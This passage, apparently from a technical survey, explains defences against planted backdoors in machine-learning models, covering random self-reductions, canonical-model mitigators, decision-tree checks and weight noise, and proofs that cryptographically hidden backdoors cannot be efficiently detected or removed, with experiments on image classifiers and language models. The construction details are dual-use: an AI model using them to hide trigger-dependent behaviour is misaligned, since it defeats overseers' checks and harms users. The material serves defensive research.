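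Voting among students would not remove a trait that shows up throughout the teacher's answers. Tang and colleagues generated artificial lists by drawing each number independently from the frequencies with which the biased teacher chose its first number. Pythia students trained on these lists acquired 40–92% of the preference that the teacher's own lists produced, and OLMo students acquired 5–36%. Any large random sample of the teacher's answers has nearly the same frequencies, so every student in the vote would receive the same signal.

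## Working out an answer from the model's answers elsewhere

An attacker can defeat a vote over noisy copies of an input by corrupting the model's answers everywhere near that input, because all the queries are made there. In June 2025, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues presented a defence at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference. It queries the model at random points, most of them far from the input, and calculates the answer from the model's answers at those points.

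### A calculator that is sometimes wrong

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a calculator adds and subtracts modulo n, which means it keeps only the remainder after division by n. It is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Repeating a calculation doesn't help, because the calculator gives the same answer each time. But to find x + y, the defender can pick a random number u and use the calculator to find x + u, then y − u, then the sum of those two results. The u's cancel, so the final result is x + y if all three calculations are right. With n = 100, x = 17, y = 25 and u = 60, the three results are 77, 65 and 42.

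Each call is wrong 15% of the time, so the chance that any of the three is wrong is at most 45%. An attempt is therefore right at least 55% of the time. If the defender repeats the attempt about 540 times with fresh random numbers, the majority answer is wrong about 1% of the time.

This works only if the errors are scattered at random. Eve could instead corrupt every sum that begins with 17. That affects only one addition in n, but the first call, 17 + u, would always be wrong. Alam and Saalmann describe a simpler version that asks for (x + r) + (y − r) with many random values of r and takes the most common result. Every pair in these queries has the same total, so Eve could corrupt all pairs with that total, which is again one addition in n.

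In a safe version, the defender picks u and v independently at random, asks the calculator for (x + u) + (y + v) and for u + v, and subtracts the second result from the first. Each call, taken alone, is equally likely to contain any pair of numbers. So whichever 15% of additions Eve corrupts, each call is wrong at most 15% of the time, and both are right at least 70% of the time. The defender must compute x + u, y + v and the final difference without the calculator, which makes the method pointless for addition. It can be useful when the model computes something much harder than these steps.

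A function that allows this has a *random self-reduction*, which is a formula

f(x) = p(x, r, f(u₁), …, f(uₖ)).

Here r is random, p is a known rule, and the query points u₁ to uₖ depend on x and r. Each query point, taken alone, must be uniformly distributed over all inputs, but the points may be related to one another. If a model is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, its k answers are all correct with probability at least 1 − kε. This bound holds for every x, including one that Eve has chosen.

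*Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise et al., 2024) traces the definition to Goldwasser and Micali, who used it in 1984 to show that certain encryption schemes are hard to break on average if the underlying problem is hard in the worst case. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld later used it to turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that is almost certainly right on any given input. A backdoored model is also right on most inputs, but an attacker has chosen which inputs it gets wrong.

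### A random line through the input

Polynomials have random self-reductions over a *finite field*, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 100 with arithmetic modulo 101. An input x is a list of n such numbers, and the right answer f(x) is a polynomial of degree d in them. Alam and Saalmann give the following method for a model M that is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs:

1. Draw a random list b of n numbers, which defines a line ℓ(t) = x* + bt through the input x*.
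2. Ask M for its answers at the d + 1 points ℓ(1), ℓ(2), …, ℓ(d + 1).
3. Find the polynomial in t, of degree at most d, that passes through these answers.
4. Output its value at t = 0, because ℓ(0) = x*.

Since b is random, each queried point is equally likely to be any input. Along the line, f depends only on t and is still a polynomial of degree at most d, so d + 1 correct values determine it.

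For degree 2, M may be wrong on at most one input in nine, and the defender queries three points. Each answer is wrong at most one time in nine, so all three are right at least two times in three. If q(t) is the polynomial along the line, the value at zero is

q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3).

For example, let f multiply two numbers modulo 101, and let x* be (5, 7). If b is (20, 30), the defender queries (25, 37), (45, 67) and (65, 97), where the right answers are 16, 86 and 43. The formula gives 48 − 258 + 43 = −167, which is 35 modulo 101, the correct product of 5 and 7. The defender never queries (5, 7), so a wrong answer there has no effect. With 45 random lines, or 135 queries, the majority answer is wrong about 1% of the time.

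A polynomial of degree 2 in 100 variables has 5,151 coefficients, so learning it from scratch takes about that many labelled examples. The random-line method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries it makes doesn't depend on the number of variables.

### The same answer from every accurate model

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues turned this idea into a general definition of security. They define a backdoor as any malicious choice among the functions that are accurate enough on average, so the definition doesn't depend on the trigger's form. A *mitigator* is a procedure that takes such a model and returns safe answers without first detecting a backdoor. It can query the model and draw labelled examples from a trusted source. A *global* mitigator produces a complete new model, while a *local* one answers one input at a time, which can be much more efficient.

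To define "safe", Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues introduce a *canonical model*, a clean model whose definition doesn't refer to the suspect one. In the tax example, it could be the model the agency would have obtained by honest training. The canonical model can also be drawn at random from a probability distribution over clean models. This distribution may depend on the task, but not on what Eve delivers.

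A mitigator is secure if, for every model with an error rate of at most ε₀, its output has nearly the same distribution as the canonical model and an error rate of at most some ε₁. The strictest version measures the difference between the distributions by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. This distance must become negligible as the defender does more work.

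Suppose Eve can deliver either an honest model or one that passes every filing from a whitelisted person, and both are accurate enough. A secure mitigator produces nearly the same output from either, so adding the whitelist gains Eve nothing. The canonical model is only accurate on average, so it may still give the wrong answer for a particular filing, but Eve can't influence which filings it gets wrong.

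This guarantee covers triggers that the attacker chooses, whereas the defence of Christiano and colleagues requires the trigger to be random. But it assumes that the attacker cannot choose the task. The labelled examples must come from a suitable distribution, such as one where the right answers lie close to a polynomial. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues regard this as the only security assumption. The defender can check the suspect model's average accuracy on trusted examples. The mitigator must also use far fewer resources than training a new model would.

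### Functions with a few large Fourier coefficients

The first construction is a global mitigator for functions of n inputs, each equal to +1 or −1. A *parity* is the product of some subset of the inputs, such as x₁x₂x₃. Every function of these inputs is a weighted sum of parities, and the weights are its *Fourier coefficients*. For example, the majority vote of three inputs is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2,

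which has four coefficients of size one half. The construction requires the right answers to be close to a function h whose coefficients are all either zero or at least some τ in size. The inputs must also be uniformly distributed.

The defender uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which queries the suspect model f and lists the parities with large coefficients without trying all 2ⁿ of them. The list includes every parity whose coefficient in f has magnitude at least 2τ/3 and none whose coefficient has magnitude below τ/2. The defender then discards Eve's coefficients and estimates a new coefficient for each listed parity from trusted examples. The new model is the sum of these parities, weighted by their new coefficients.

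Eve can affect the new model only through the list, and the proof shows that every sufficiently accurate f gives the same list. If f and h each have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)² on the labelled data, the root-mean-square difference between them is at most τ/3. The square of this difference equals the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients, so no coefficient differs by more than τ/3. Every parity in h therefore has a coefficient of at least 2τ/3 in f, and every other parity has a coefficient of at most τ/3. The algorithm returns exactly the parities in h, except with negligible probability.

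For yes-or-no answers, this argument allows an error rate of up to (τ/12)². If the right answer is the majority of three of the n input bits, τ is one half and the model may be wrong on up to one input in 576. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that the method cannot tolerate a mean squared error as high as τ², because Eve could then leave out a whole parity and the algorithm would not find it.

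Suitable functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the inputs. If the right answer depends on about log₂ n of the n inputs, the known method for learning it from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps, and computer scientists conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. The mitigator takes polynomial time because it can query the suspect model at chosen points.

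However, the model must be very accurate. For these functions τ can be as small as 2/n, so the model can be wrong on at most one input in 36n². When n is 1,000, that is one in 36 million, and checking an error rate that low would take about 100 million trusted examples.

### Linear functions

The other constructions are local mitigators for models that output real numbers. In the simplest case, the right answer is close to a linear function, and inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region, such as a ball. A *convex* region contains the straight line between any two of its points.

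The line with a spike is a one-dimensional case. Suppose Eve raises the line to 1 at every input within 0.05 of 0.4, which would defeat averaging over that window. The defender can pick a side of 0.4 with probability proportional to its length, choose two random points on that side, draw a straight line through the model's answers there, and read off the line's value at 0.4. Each point is then uniformly distributed over all inputs. The corrupted window covers 10% of inputs, so both points miss it at least 80% of the time. When they do, the result is exactly 0.4, so the median over many pairs is also 0.4.

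In higher dimensions, the obvious random self-reduction is to pick a random point u and add the model's answers at u and x* − u. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain that this fails because x* − u may lie outside the region, and because its distribution depends on x*, so Eve might be able to corrupt the points where it tends to fall.

The defender instead uses a random line, drawing a point x uniformly from the region and following the line from x* through x to the edge. The defender then picks a second point x′ on this line. This point must also be uniformly distributed over the region, so the defender can't draw it uniformly from the line. Suppose the region is a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions and x* is the centre. Half of the points drawn uniformly from the line would land within 0.5 of the centre. That inner ball contains only 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the region's volume, so Eve could corrupt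 the model's answers at all of these points without any detectable loss of accuracy.

The volume within distance r of x* in a given narrow range of directions grows as rⁿ. If the line has length t, the defender therefore draws the distance r′ to the second point with probability density n(r′)ⁿ⁻¹/tⁿ. This gives both points the right distribution. If r is the distance to the first point, the estimate at x* is

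(r f(x′) − r′ f(x)) / (r − r′).

The formula magnifies small errors. In 100 dimensions, almost all the volume is near the edge, and the quartiles of the distance from x* are 98.6% and 99.7% of the way along the line. Two points at those quartiles are only 1.1% of the line's length apart, but the defender extrapolates from them across the whole line. Errors of equal size in the two answers can produce an error 182 times as large at x*. The method discards pairs that are too close together and takes the median of the other estimates.

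For a final error of at most δ in n dimensions, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on at least 99% of inputs. Its answers on the remaining 1% can be anything. The right answers must also be within δ/(20n) of a linear function. In 100 dimensions, a final error of at most 0.1 requires both to hold to within 0.00005.

The number of queries doesn't depend on n. According to the constants in the proof, 6,400 queries are enough to keep the failure probability below 0.02%. Fitting a linear function of 100 variables from scratch takes only about 101 accurate labelled examples, so at this size the method saves labelled data but not computation.

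The canonical model is the linear function itself, so the defence also removes useful exceptions. The theorem allows up to 1% of the correct answers to differ from the linear function, but the defence still gives the linear answer at those inputs. For example, it would remove a correct second spike at 0.7 along with Eve's spike at 0.4.

Eve can still control where the answer falls within the permitted error δ. The defender can limit this control by random rounding, which means adding a random amount to the answer and rounding down to a multiple of, say, 10δ. The result then differs from the canonical model's answer, rounded in the same way, at most about 10% of the time, but the possible error grows to 11δ.

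An improved method removes all systematic bias if the errors in the trusted labels are random and symmetric. The defender estimates Eve's bias by comparing the model's answers with trusted labels, subtracts it, and averages the medians of several batches of results. The average answer at every input then equals the canonical one, though Eve can still influence how widely the answers vary.

The improved method also reduces the growth in error from 20n to n^(9/10) for sufficiently large n. However, with the stated number of labelled examples, the theorem's error formula reaches this rate only above about 10⁵¹ dimensions, so the improvement is theoretical and makes no practical difference.

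### Polynomials over the real numbers

For a polynomial of degree d, the defender draws d + 1 points on a random line, using the same density as before. The defender then fits a polynomial to the model's answers, reads off its value at x* and takes the median over many lines. To limit the final error to δ, the proof needs a model accurate to

δ / (4(80nd²)ᵈ)

on all but a fraction 1/(20d) of inputs. The table shows the accuracy needed for a final error of 0.1. The linear column uses the separate theorem for linear functions, and 3,072 is the number of values in a 32-by-32 colour image.

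| Dimensions | Linear | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0005 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 3,072 | 0.000002 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |

Standard 32-bit arithmetic is accurate to about seven significant digits, so rounding alone would usually break the requirement for degree 2. The constants come from a worst-case proof, so a real model might need less accuracy. But Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that rapid error growth is unavoidable for any defence that must come close to the true polynomial at every input.

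The argument uses two polynomials on the unit ball. One is 0 everywhere, and the other is (1 − |x|²)^(d/2), where |x| is the distance from the centre. Their values at the centre are 0 and 1, but they are nearly equal on most of the ball, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. In 100 dimensions with d = 8, they differ by less than 0.0001 on 99.5% of the ball. A model that outputs 0 everywhere is therefore accurate for both tasks, and a defender can't tell from its answers whether the right answer at the centre is 0 or 1. In general, the error must grow by a factor of at least about n^(d/4).

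Finite fields avoid this problem because arithmetic in them is exact. An answer is either right or wrong, so there are no small errors to magnify.

### Tasks without suitable structure

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that no such defence can work for every distribution and still be more efficient than learning from scratch. They rely on a theorem Feldman published in 2009 about learners that must succeed on every distribution of inputs. If such a learner uses both random examples and queries to the correct function, it can do without the queries by drawing a large enough random sample and treating it as the whole distribution. It knows the label of every input in the sample, so it can answer its own queries.

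Even a completely honest model would therefore give such a learner no general advantage over random examples. This result does not apply to the three constructions because they work only when inputs are uniformly distributed over a known region, and a finite sample is very far from uniform.

A uniform distribution is not enough on its own, though. Suppose the right answer at each input is chosen independently at random, so it can't be worked out from the answers at other inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a query to the correct function then helps no more than a labelled example, up to a constant factor. Their argument concerns efficiency, but security fails here too. If Eve reverses the answer at x*, the defender can tell only if x* is among the trusted examples.

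*Average-Case Complexity* describes a related limit for problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A theorem of Feigenbaum and Fortnow essentially rules out using reductions of this kind, in which each query is random when taken alone, to reduce every NP problem to average cases of another NP problem. The theorem doesn't exclude random self-reductions for particular problems or settle whether everyday tasks have them.

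### Language and trained networks

Alam and Saalmann's notes from the 2026 MIT lecture list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way. Random self-reducibility would require a way to turn any prompt into several others that each look like an ordinary random prompt, and a rule for working out the right answer to the original prompt from the right answers to the others.

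Paraphrasing does not meet the first requirement, because every paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original, and a backdoor triggered by the topic can respond to all of the paraphrases. Splitting a question into smaller ones has the same weakness when the parts still reveal the subject. Many questions also seem to fail the second requirement. For example, the capital of Burkina Faso can't be worked out from correct answers about random other cities, because facts of this kind are largely independent.

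Some tasks posed in words have the structure that the random-line method needs. For example, a defender could use the method to protect a language model's answers to multiplication problems modulo 101, as long as the model got enough of them right. But this structure comes from the arithmetic, and the defender has to recognise the problem and know the rule in advance.

Erata and colleagues, who include Goldwasser, automated the search for such rules in work published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Their program, Bitween, evaluates a function at random related points and uses regression to look for an equation that links the values. It then simplifies the equation and tries to prove it algebraically. One result was the first known random self-reduction for the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which many neural networks use:

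σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

Bitween found reductions for 43 of 80 mathematical functions using a fixed set of query types, such as x + r and x − r. The total rose to 64 when a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, could propose other query types and test them with Bitween's tools. Without those tools, the same language model found reductions for about 51 functions (64%) and produced 172 equations that failed the automatic check, compared with 26 when it had the tools.

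These reductions can correct a faulty implementation of the sigmoid, such as one that uses an inaccurate approximation for some inputs. They do not remove a backdoor from a network, because Eve would hide it in the weights that connect the sigmoids, and a reduction for each part does not in general give one for the whole network. Working over the real numbers also causes the problem that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues had found with x* − u. Erata and colleagues drew their test values from the range −10 to 10, and when x is fixed and r is random in that range, x + r is not uniformly distributed over it.

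Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues suggest looking for broader classes of functions that are common in real data and have random self-reductions. They also suggest drawing on the suspect model's weights or architecture, which their constructions do not use. Alam and Saalmann ask whether a defender could combine distant queries with randomized smoothing, which needs less structure in the task.

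## Special cases that no efficient procedure can find or remove

Smoothing and relearning work when nearby inputs, nearby functions or answers on distant inputs indicate the right answer. Cryptographers can build functions for which none of these gives usable information, and an attacker can hide a special case in such a function.

### Backdoors that no test reveals

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues define an undetectable backdoor by comparing two training procedures. The honest procedure returns a classifier h. The attacker's procedure returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key, and anyone with the key can turn any input x into a nearby x′ that h̃ classifies differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h from h̃ noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

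In the *black-box* version, the algorithm can only submit inputs and read the answers. An attacker can plant a backdoor of this kind in any classifier with a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. For example, Eve's tax model could treat the last digits of the amounts in a filing as a signature on the rest of it, and pass every filing with a valid signature. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find a filing on which this model and the original differ. Even someone who has seen many signed filings can't feasibly produce a new one without the key. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also show how to make such a backdoor survive further training.

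However, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* points out that anyone who can read the weights can easily find the part of the network that checks signatures. In the stronger *white-box* version of undetectability, the algorithm trying to detect the backdoor sees all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for only two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer. One is the cosine network whose backdoor survives smoothing over inputs. The other uses ReLU neurons, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise.

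In the honest ReLU network, the hidden weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The attacker instead draws them with extra variance in one secret direction, which involves only a few of the input coordinates, and triggers the backdoor by adding a multiple of that direction to an input. Finding the direction from the weights is an instance of sparse PCA, a statistical problem that computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can solve for suitable parameter settings. In both networks, the attacker runs the honest training algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who supplied those numbers and could verify the training would therefore be safe from this attack, but proving that the training was honest takes considerably more work than the training itself.

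These theorems don't show that the key lets the attacker do something no one else can. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the cosine network, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

### One changed answer in an obfuscated program

The defender has an easier task in the game that Christiano and colleagues defined. It receives either the original function f with a random input x or the backdoored function f* with its trigger x*, and only has to decide which pair it has. With unlimited time, the defender almost always wins if the special case is rare enough.

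Their Theorem 5.2 shows that a defender with limited time may do no better than guessing. It covers the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are programs made of AND, OR and NOT gates that turn n input bits into a yes or no. The attacker changes the circuit's output on one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. For every polynomial p(n), no polynomial-time defender can guarantee winning with probability ½ + 1/p(n).

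Suppose the inputs have 256 bits and each circuit takes at most a million bits to write down. The VC dimension is then at most a million, so a defender with unlimited time would fail with probability at most 15 × 1,000,000/2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁰. The defender has all the evidence needed to spot the trigger, but no efficient procedure can use it.

The proof needs two cryptographic tools. The first is a *pseudorandom function*, which combines a secret key K with an input and outputs a bit. To anyone without the key, the outputs look like coin tosses. The function is *puncturable* if the owner of K can make a reduced key that gives the correct output everywhere except at one chosen input, where the output still looks like a coin toss.

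A standard construction builds a binary tree by starting from K and repeatedly expanding each number into two random-looking ones. The bits of the input select a path from the root to a leaf. To puncture the key at x*, the owner hands over only the numbers that branch off the path to x*, 256 of them for a 256-bit input. These are enough to compute every leaf except the one for x*.

The second tool, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, rewrites a circuit without changing its behaviour. If two circuits of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Cryptographers have constructed obfuscators whose security rests on well-studied assumptions, though Bogdanov and colleagues describe them as far from practical.

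The attacker picks a random K and obfuscates the circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with this key. The result is f. After learning x*, the attacker builds f* by obfuscating a circuit that uses the punctured key everywhere except at x*, where it outputs a stored bit, the opposite of f(x*). The proof also uses a third function, f̃, built in the same way as f* but with the correct bit stored. It then goes from one side of the game to the other in three steps:

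1. The pair (f, x) with a random x has the same distribution as (f, x*), because x* is random too.
2. No efficient algorithm can tell (f, x*) from (f̃, x*), because f and f̃ give the same answer to every input and the obfuscation hides how they compute it.
3. No efficient algorithm can tell (f̃, x*) from (f*, x*). The two circuits differ only in the stored bit, and to someone who has only the punctured key, the correct bit looks like a coin toss, and so does its opposite.

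To distinguish (f, x) from (f*, x*), a defender would have to detect a difference at one of these steps, and no efficient algorithm can detect a difference at any of them.

### Why a good smoother would be a detector

The theorem also limits smoothing. Take any efficient procedure that receives a function and an input and returns a smoothed answer, whether by voting over noisy inputs, sampling nearby functions or training students. Suppose it changes the answer on a share a of ordinary inputs and restores the original answer at the trigger with probability b. A defender can run this procedure and reject the input whenever the smoothed answer differs from the function's own. This wins the game with probability

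½(1 − a) + ½b = ½ + (b − a)/2.

By Theorem 5.2, b cannot be noticeably larger than a, so against this attack a smoother that changes 1% of ordinary answers can restore only about 1% of triggered ones. Trusted examples of the original function don't help, because f* gives the same answers everywhere except at x*.

The usual methods fail in this way. Because f is pseudorandom, a student trained on its answers can predict new ones no better than chance, so a and b are both about one half. A vote over inputs that differ from x* in a few bits also does no better than chance.

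The function in the proof does nothing useful and looks random everywhere. The theorem therefore rules out an efficient smoother that works for every polynomial-size circuit, but not one that works for the functions people want to use.

### Answers that do not depend on the suspect model

A mitigator that reproduces a canonical model gives answers with nearly the same distribution whichever accurate model Eve delivers, so its answer at x* reveals almost nothing about whether she delivered f or f*. Such a mitigator is not designed to restore f(x*).

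Comparing the suspect model's answer with the canonical model's is a poor test for triggers, since honestly trained models also disagree with each other. If the two models are each right on 90% of ordinary tax filings and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of those filings. Eve might also choose a trigger at which the canonical model makes the error she wants, in which case the two models agree and the comparison misses the trigger.

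This only partly explains why the known mitigators don't contradict Theorem 5.2. If the trigger is random, the comparison in this example still wins the game 82% of the time, which the theorem rules out for arbitrary circuits. The rest of the explanation is that the mitigators work only for tasks with a suitable structure, such as those where the right answers are close to a linear function. A pseudorandom function has no structure that an efficient procedure could use.

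### Questions with many right answers

The comparison also assumes that each question has a single right answer. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) examined the case without this assumption in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*. In their setting, the trainer is honest and the attacker looks for inputs on which the finished model fails. A detection defence must flag those inputs, while a mitigation defence may either flag them or answer them correctly.

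Gluch and Goldwasser proved that, for classification, a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does. The defender can turn a detector into a mitigator by passing on the model's answer with the detector's flag, and a mitigator into a detector by flagging any input on which the mitigator and the model disagree. They add that it is unclear whether the equivalence holds when the trainer may be the attacker.

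When a question has many valid answers, two good models usually give different ones, so the comparison would flag almost everything. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed such a task where mitigation is possible but detection is not. Every question has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to a question at level k is itself a question at level k + ⌊√k⌋ or higher. A model trained on K examples can answer questions only up to a level roughly proportional to K. The attacker feeds the model its own answers, and after a number of rounds proportional to √K, the model produces a question it can't answer.

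Half of all questions are encrypted so that nobody without the right key can see their level. The attacker can therefore present the hard question in a form that a detector cannot distinguish from an ordinary one, even if the detector has any polynomial number of examples in K. A mitigator can produce a valid answer without knowing the level by drawing a number of fresh examples proportional to √K, which is on the order of a thousand if K is a million.

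The task is artificial, and the proof relies on several strong cryptographic assumptions. The theorem assumes an honest trainer, so it does not cover planted backdoors. But language models also choose among many valid answers, so a smoother for text might work without being a detector.

### Checking the depth of a decision tree

Obfuscation defeats the defender by hiding how a circuit reaches its answer. In a simpler model, the computation can reveal a special case. A *decision tree* checks one bit of the input at a time, and each result determines which bit it checks next, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. Christiano and colleagues found a defence for trees with at most s leaves when all inputs are equally likely. The defender runs the tree once and looks at the leaf's depth, which is the number of different bits checked on the way.

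A fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs reaches a given leaf at depth k. For a tree with s leaves, the defender chooses an error rate δ and rejects any input whose leaf satisfies 2⁻ᵏ ≤ δ/s. With 1,000 leaves and an error rate of 1%, the defender rejects every input that reaches depth 17 or more.

Few ordinary inputs fail this test. Each leaf that is too deep receives at most a fraction δ/s of inputs, and there are at most s such leaves, so together they receive at most a fraction δ.

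The trigger almost always fails it. Suppose x* reaches depth k in the original tree and depth k* in the backdoored one. The two paths check at most k + k* bits in total. Any input that matches x* on those bits reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on at least a 2^−(k+k*) fraction of all inputs. If the backdoor changes few answers, k or k* must therefore be large. Since x* is random, it probably reaches a shallow leaf in the original tree, so its leaf in the backdoored tree must be deep. With 1,000 leaves and an error rate of 1%, the argument works if the backdoor changes the answer on fewer than one input in ten billion.

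The defence uses no smoothing or examples, and takes about as long as running the tree once. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient way to learn such trees from random examples. They call this kind of defence *mechanistic* because it examines how the model computes its answer at the suspect input.

Extending the idea to other models may be difficult. Thomas Read found a formula whose special case cannot be detected by looking for a logic gate that receives an unusual combination of signals. The formula agrees with a very simple one, "the last two bits are both 1", on every input except one, the trigger. On random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, so no gate receives a rare combination at the trigger. The defender would first have to rewrite the formula in a form that exposes the special case.

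### Undetectable backdoors in deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to networks of any depth and to detectors with unlimited computing power. The honest and backdoored weights have nearly the same probability distribution, so no test can reliably tell them apart. The theorem requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix A that compresses n input numbers into m numbers, with m smaller than n. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Vafa also presented the result in an MIT lecture, for which Alam and Saalmann took notes.

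The backdoor is a secret vector z of whole numbers for which Az is almost zero. Adding z to an input hardly changes the network's output, so the attacker can produce two clearly different inputs with nearly the same output. This is the reverse of the usual backdoor, in which a small change to the input flips the answer. Networks of this kind with no planted backdoor also contain such vectors, because m numbers cannot keep all the possible inputs well apart. Finding a comparably good vector without the key is infeasible under a standard assumption from lattice-based cryptography.

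Voting over noisy inputs doesn't remove this backdoor. The first layer is linear, so for any noise ε,

A(x + z + ε) = A(x + ε) + Az,

and each noisy copy of x + z gets almost the same output as the matching noisy copy of x. Training a new network with a fresh random first layer should remove it, because the attacker made z to fit A.

The hiding is imperfect at realistic sizes. The distance between the two distributions is roughly proportional to √(m/n), so, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a distance of 1% requires a first layer that compresses its input 10,000-fold.

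*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, published in May 2026, instead adapts the ReLU construction to ResNet18 and the Vision Transformer, two widely used kinds of image classifier. The attacker finds a direction in a layer near the output that separates two classes, such as ships and trucks, and amplifies the weights along it. An optimisation program then finds a subtle change to the image that pushes the activations in this direction. The claim that no efficient test can detect the altered weights is only a conjecture here. The proof for the ReLU network assumes normally distributed weights and a random direction, but the exact distribution of trained weights is unknown and the new direction is not random. The conjecture assumes that the defender cannot train clean networks for comparison.

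The experimenters tried to remove the backdoor by pruning (deleting weights), clipping (capping large weights) and adding noise to the weights. They limited the loss of clean accuracy to about 5% in each case. The table gives the percentage of triggered images that received the attacker's label in five of the 16 cases. The clean network had no backdoor but was tested on the same triggered images.

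| Network and change of label | Clean network | Backdoored | Pruned | Clipped | Noisy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, basophil to eosinophil | 0 | 89 | 75 | 92 | 93 |
| ResNet18, ship to truck | 33 | 93 | 93 | 92 | 85 |
| ResNet18, erythroblast to basophil | 49 | 90 | 66 | 54 | 55 |
| ResNet18, lymphocytes to debris | 27 | 88 | 99 | 35 | 68 |
| Transformer, carcinoma to melanoma | 88 | 99 | 99 | 81 | 74 |

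In the erythroblast case, clipping and noise both brought the attack success rate close to the clean network's 49%, and a defender can't expect a repaired network to do better than a clean one. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that none of the methods neutralised the backdoor without making the network unusable. In the first two cases, though, clipping and noise achieved little or nothing. Planting the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by up to nine percentage points in ResNet18 but by no more than three in the transformer.

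The backdoor is hard to remove because it uses a direction that the clean network already relies on to tell the two classes apart, so damaging that direction also damages ordinary behaviour. In the clean transformer, the trigger alone caused 88% of the carcinoma images to be classified as melanoma, so most of the special case existed before the backdoor was planted.

### Whether training could produce such special cases

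Christiano and colleagues agree that ordinary training is unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related result about backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of training examples. Let V be the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. If training on labelled examples makes the backdoor respond to the right inputs, anyone can predict V on a new input by running the trained model and checking whether the backdoor responds. The training procedure is therefore a way of learning V, so the attacker cannot plant the backdoor this way if V is too hard to learn. When the attacker succeeds, a defender with equally many labelled examples can recover V by repeating the training.

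Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together, but both stayed at chance when recovering the key required solving a hard lattice problem.

This result is of limited help to a defender who faces an unknown backdoor, because it requires labelled examples of the trigger. It also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor. It doesn't apply to Eve, who can write a cryptographic check directly into the weights. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who did this in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

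Christiano and colleagues reply that a trained network may still be obfuscated in a looser sense, since how trained networks compute their answers is still an active research problem. This is a serious obstacle for mechanistic defences like the one for decision trees, but less clearly one for smoothing, which does not require understanding the weights. Relearning fails on the function in Theorem 5.2 because no efficient algorithm can learn it from examples, whereas an efficient algorithm did produce the trained network.

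A defender who controls the training has information that the defender in the theorem lacks. If the theorem's defender had the original key K, they could compute the correct bit at x* and spot the trigger immediately. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the training data and a record of training might similarly help a defender detect a deceptively aligned model, and they propose studying versions of the game in which the defender knows more about how the function was made.

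## Adding noise to weights, averaging them and flattening the loss

A defender who receives only a finished network, as the tax agency does, can still change its weights. If a special case depends on a few weights, or on a precise balance between them, small changes might break it before they harm ordinary behaviour. In the example of the line with a spike, noise moved the spike when it shifted the neuron's thresholds, but not when it changed only the spike's height.

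### Random noise

The simplest method adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested this on image classifiers backdoored by poisoning 10% of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the noise cut clean accuracy from 85–87% to 21–24%, but the trigger still worked on 91–97% of images. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, clean accuracy fell to 11–13% and the trigger worked on 42–51%.

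The noise therefore ruined ordinary behaviour before it removed the backdoor. Some of the remaining attack success may come from damaged networks that give the attacker's label to many images, with or without a trigger. Christiano and colleagues had suggested weight noise as a way to sample a typical function near the suspect one with little compute. These results don't rule out that this could work at other noise levels, but they provide no evidence that the backdoor breaks first.

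### Noise aimed at the most sensitive neurons

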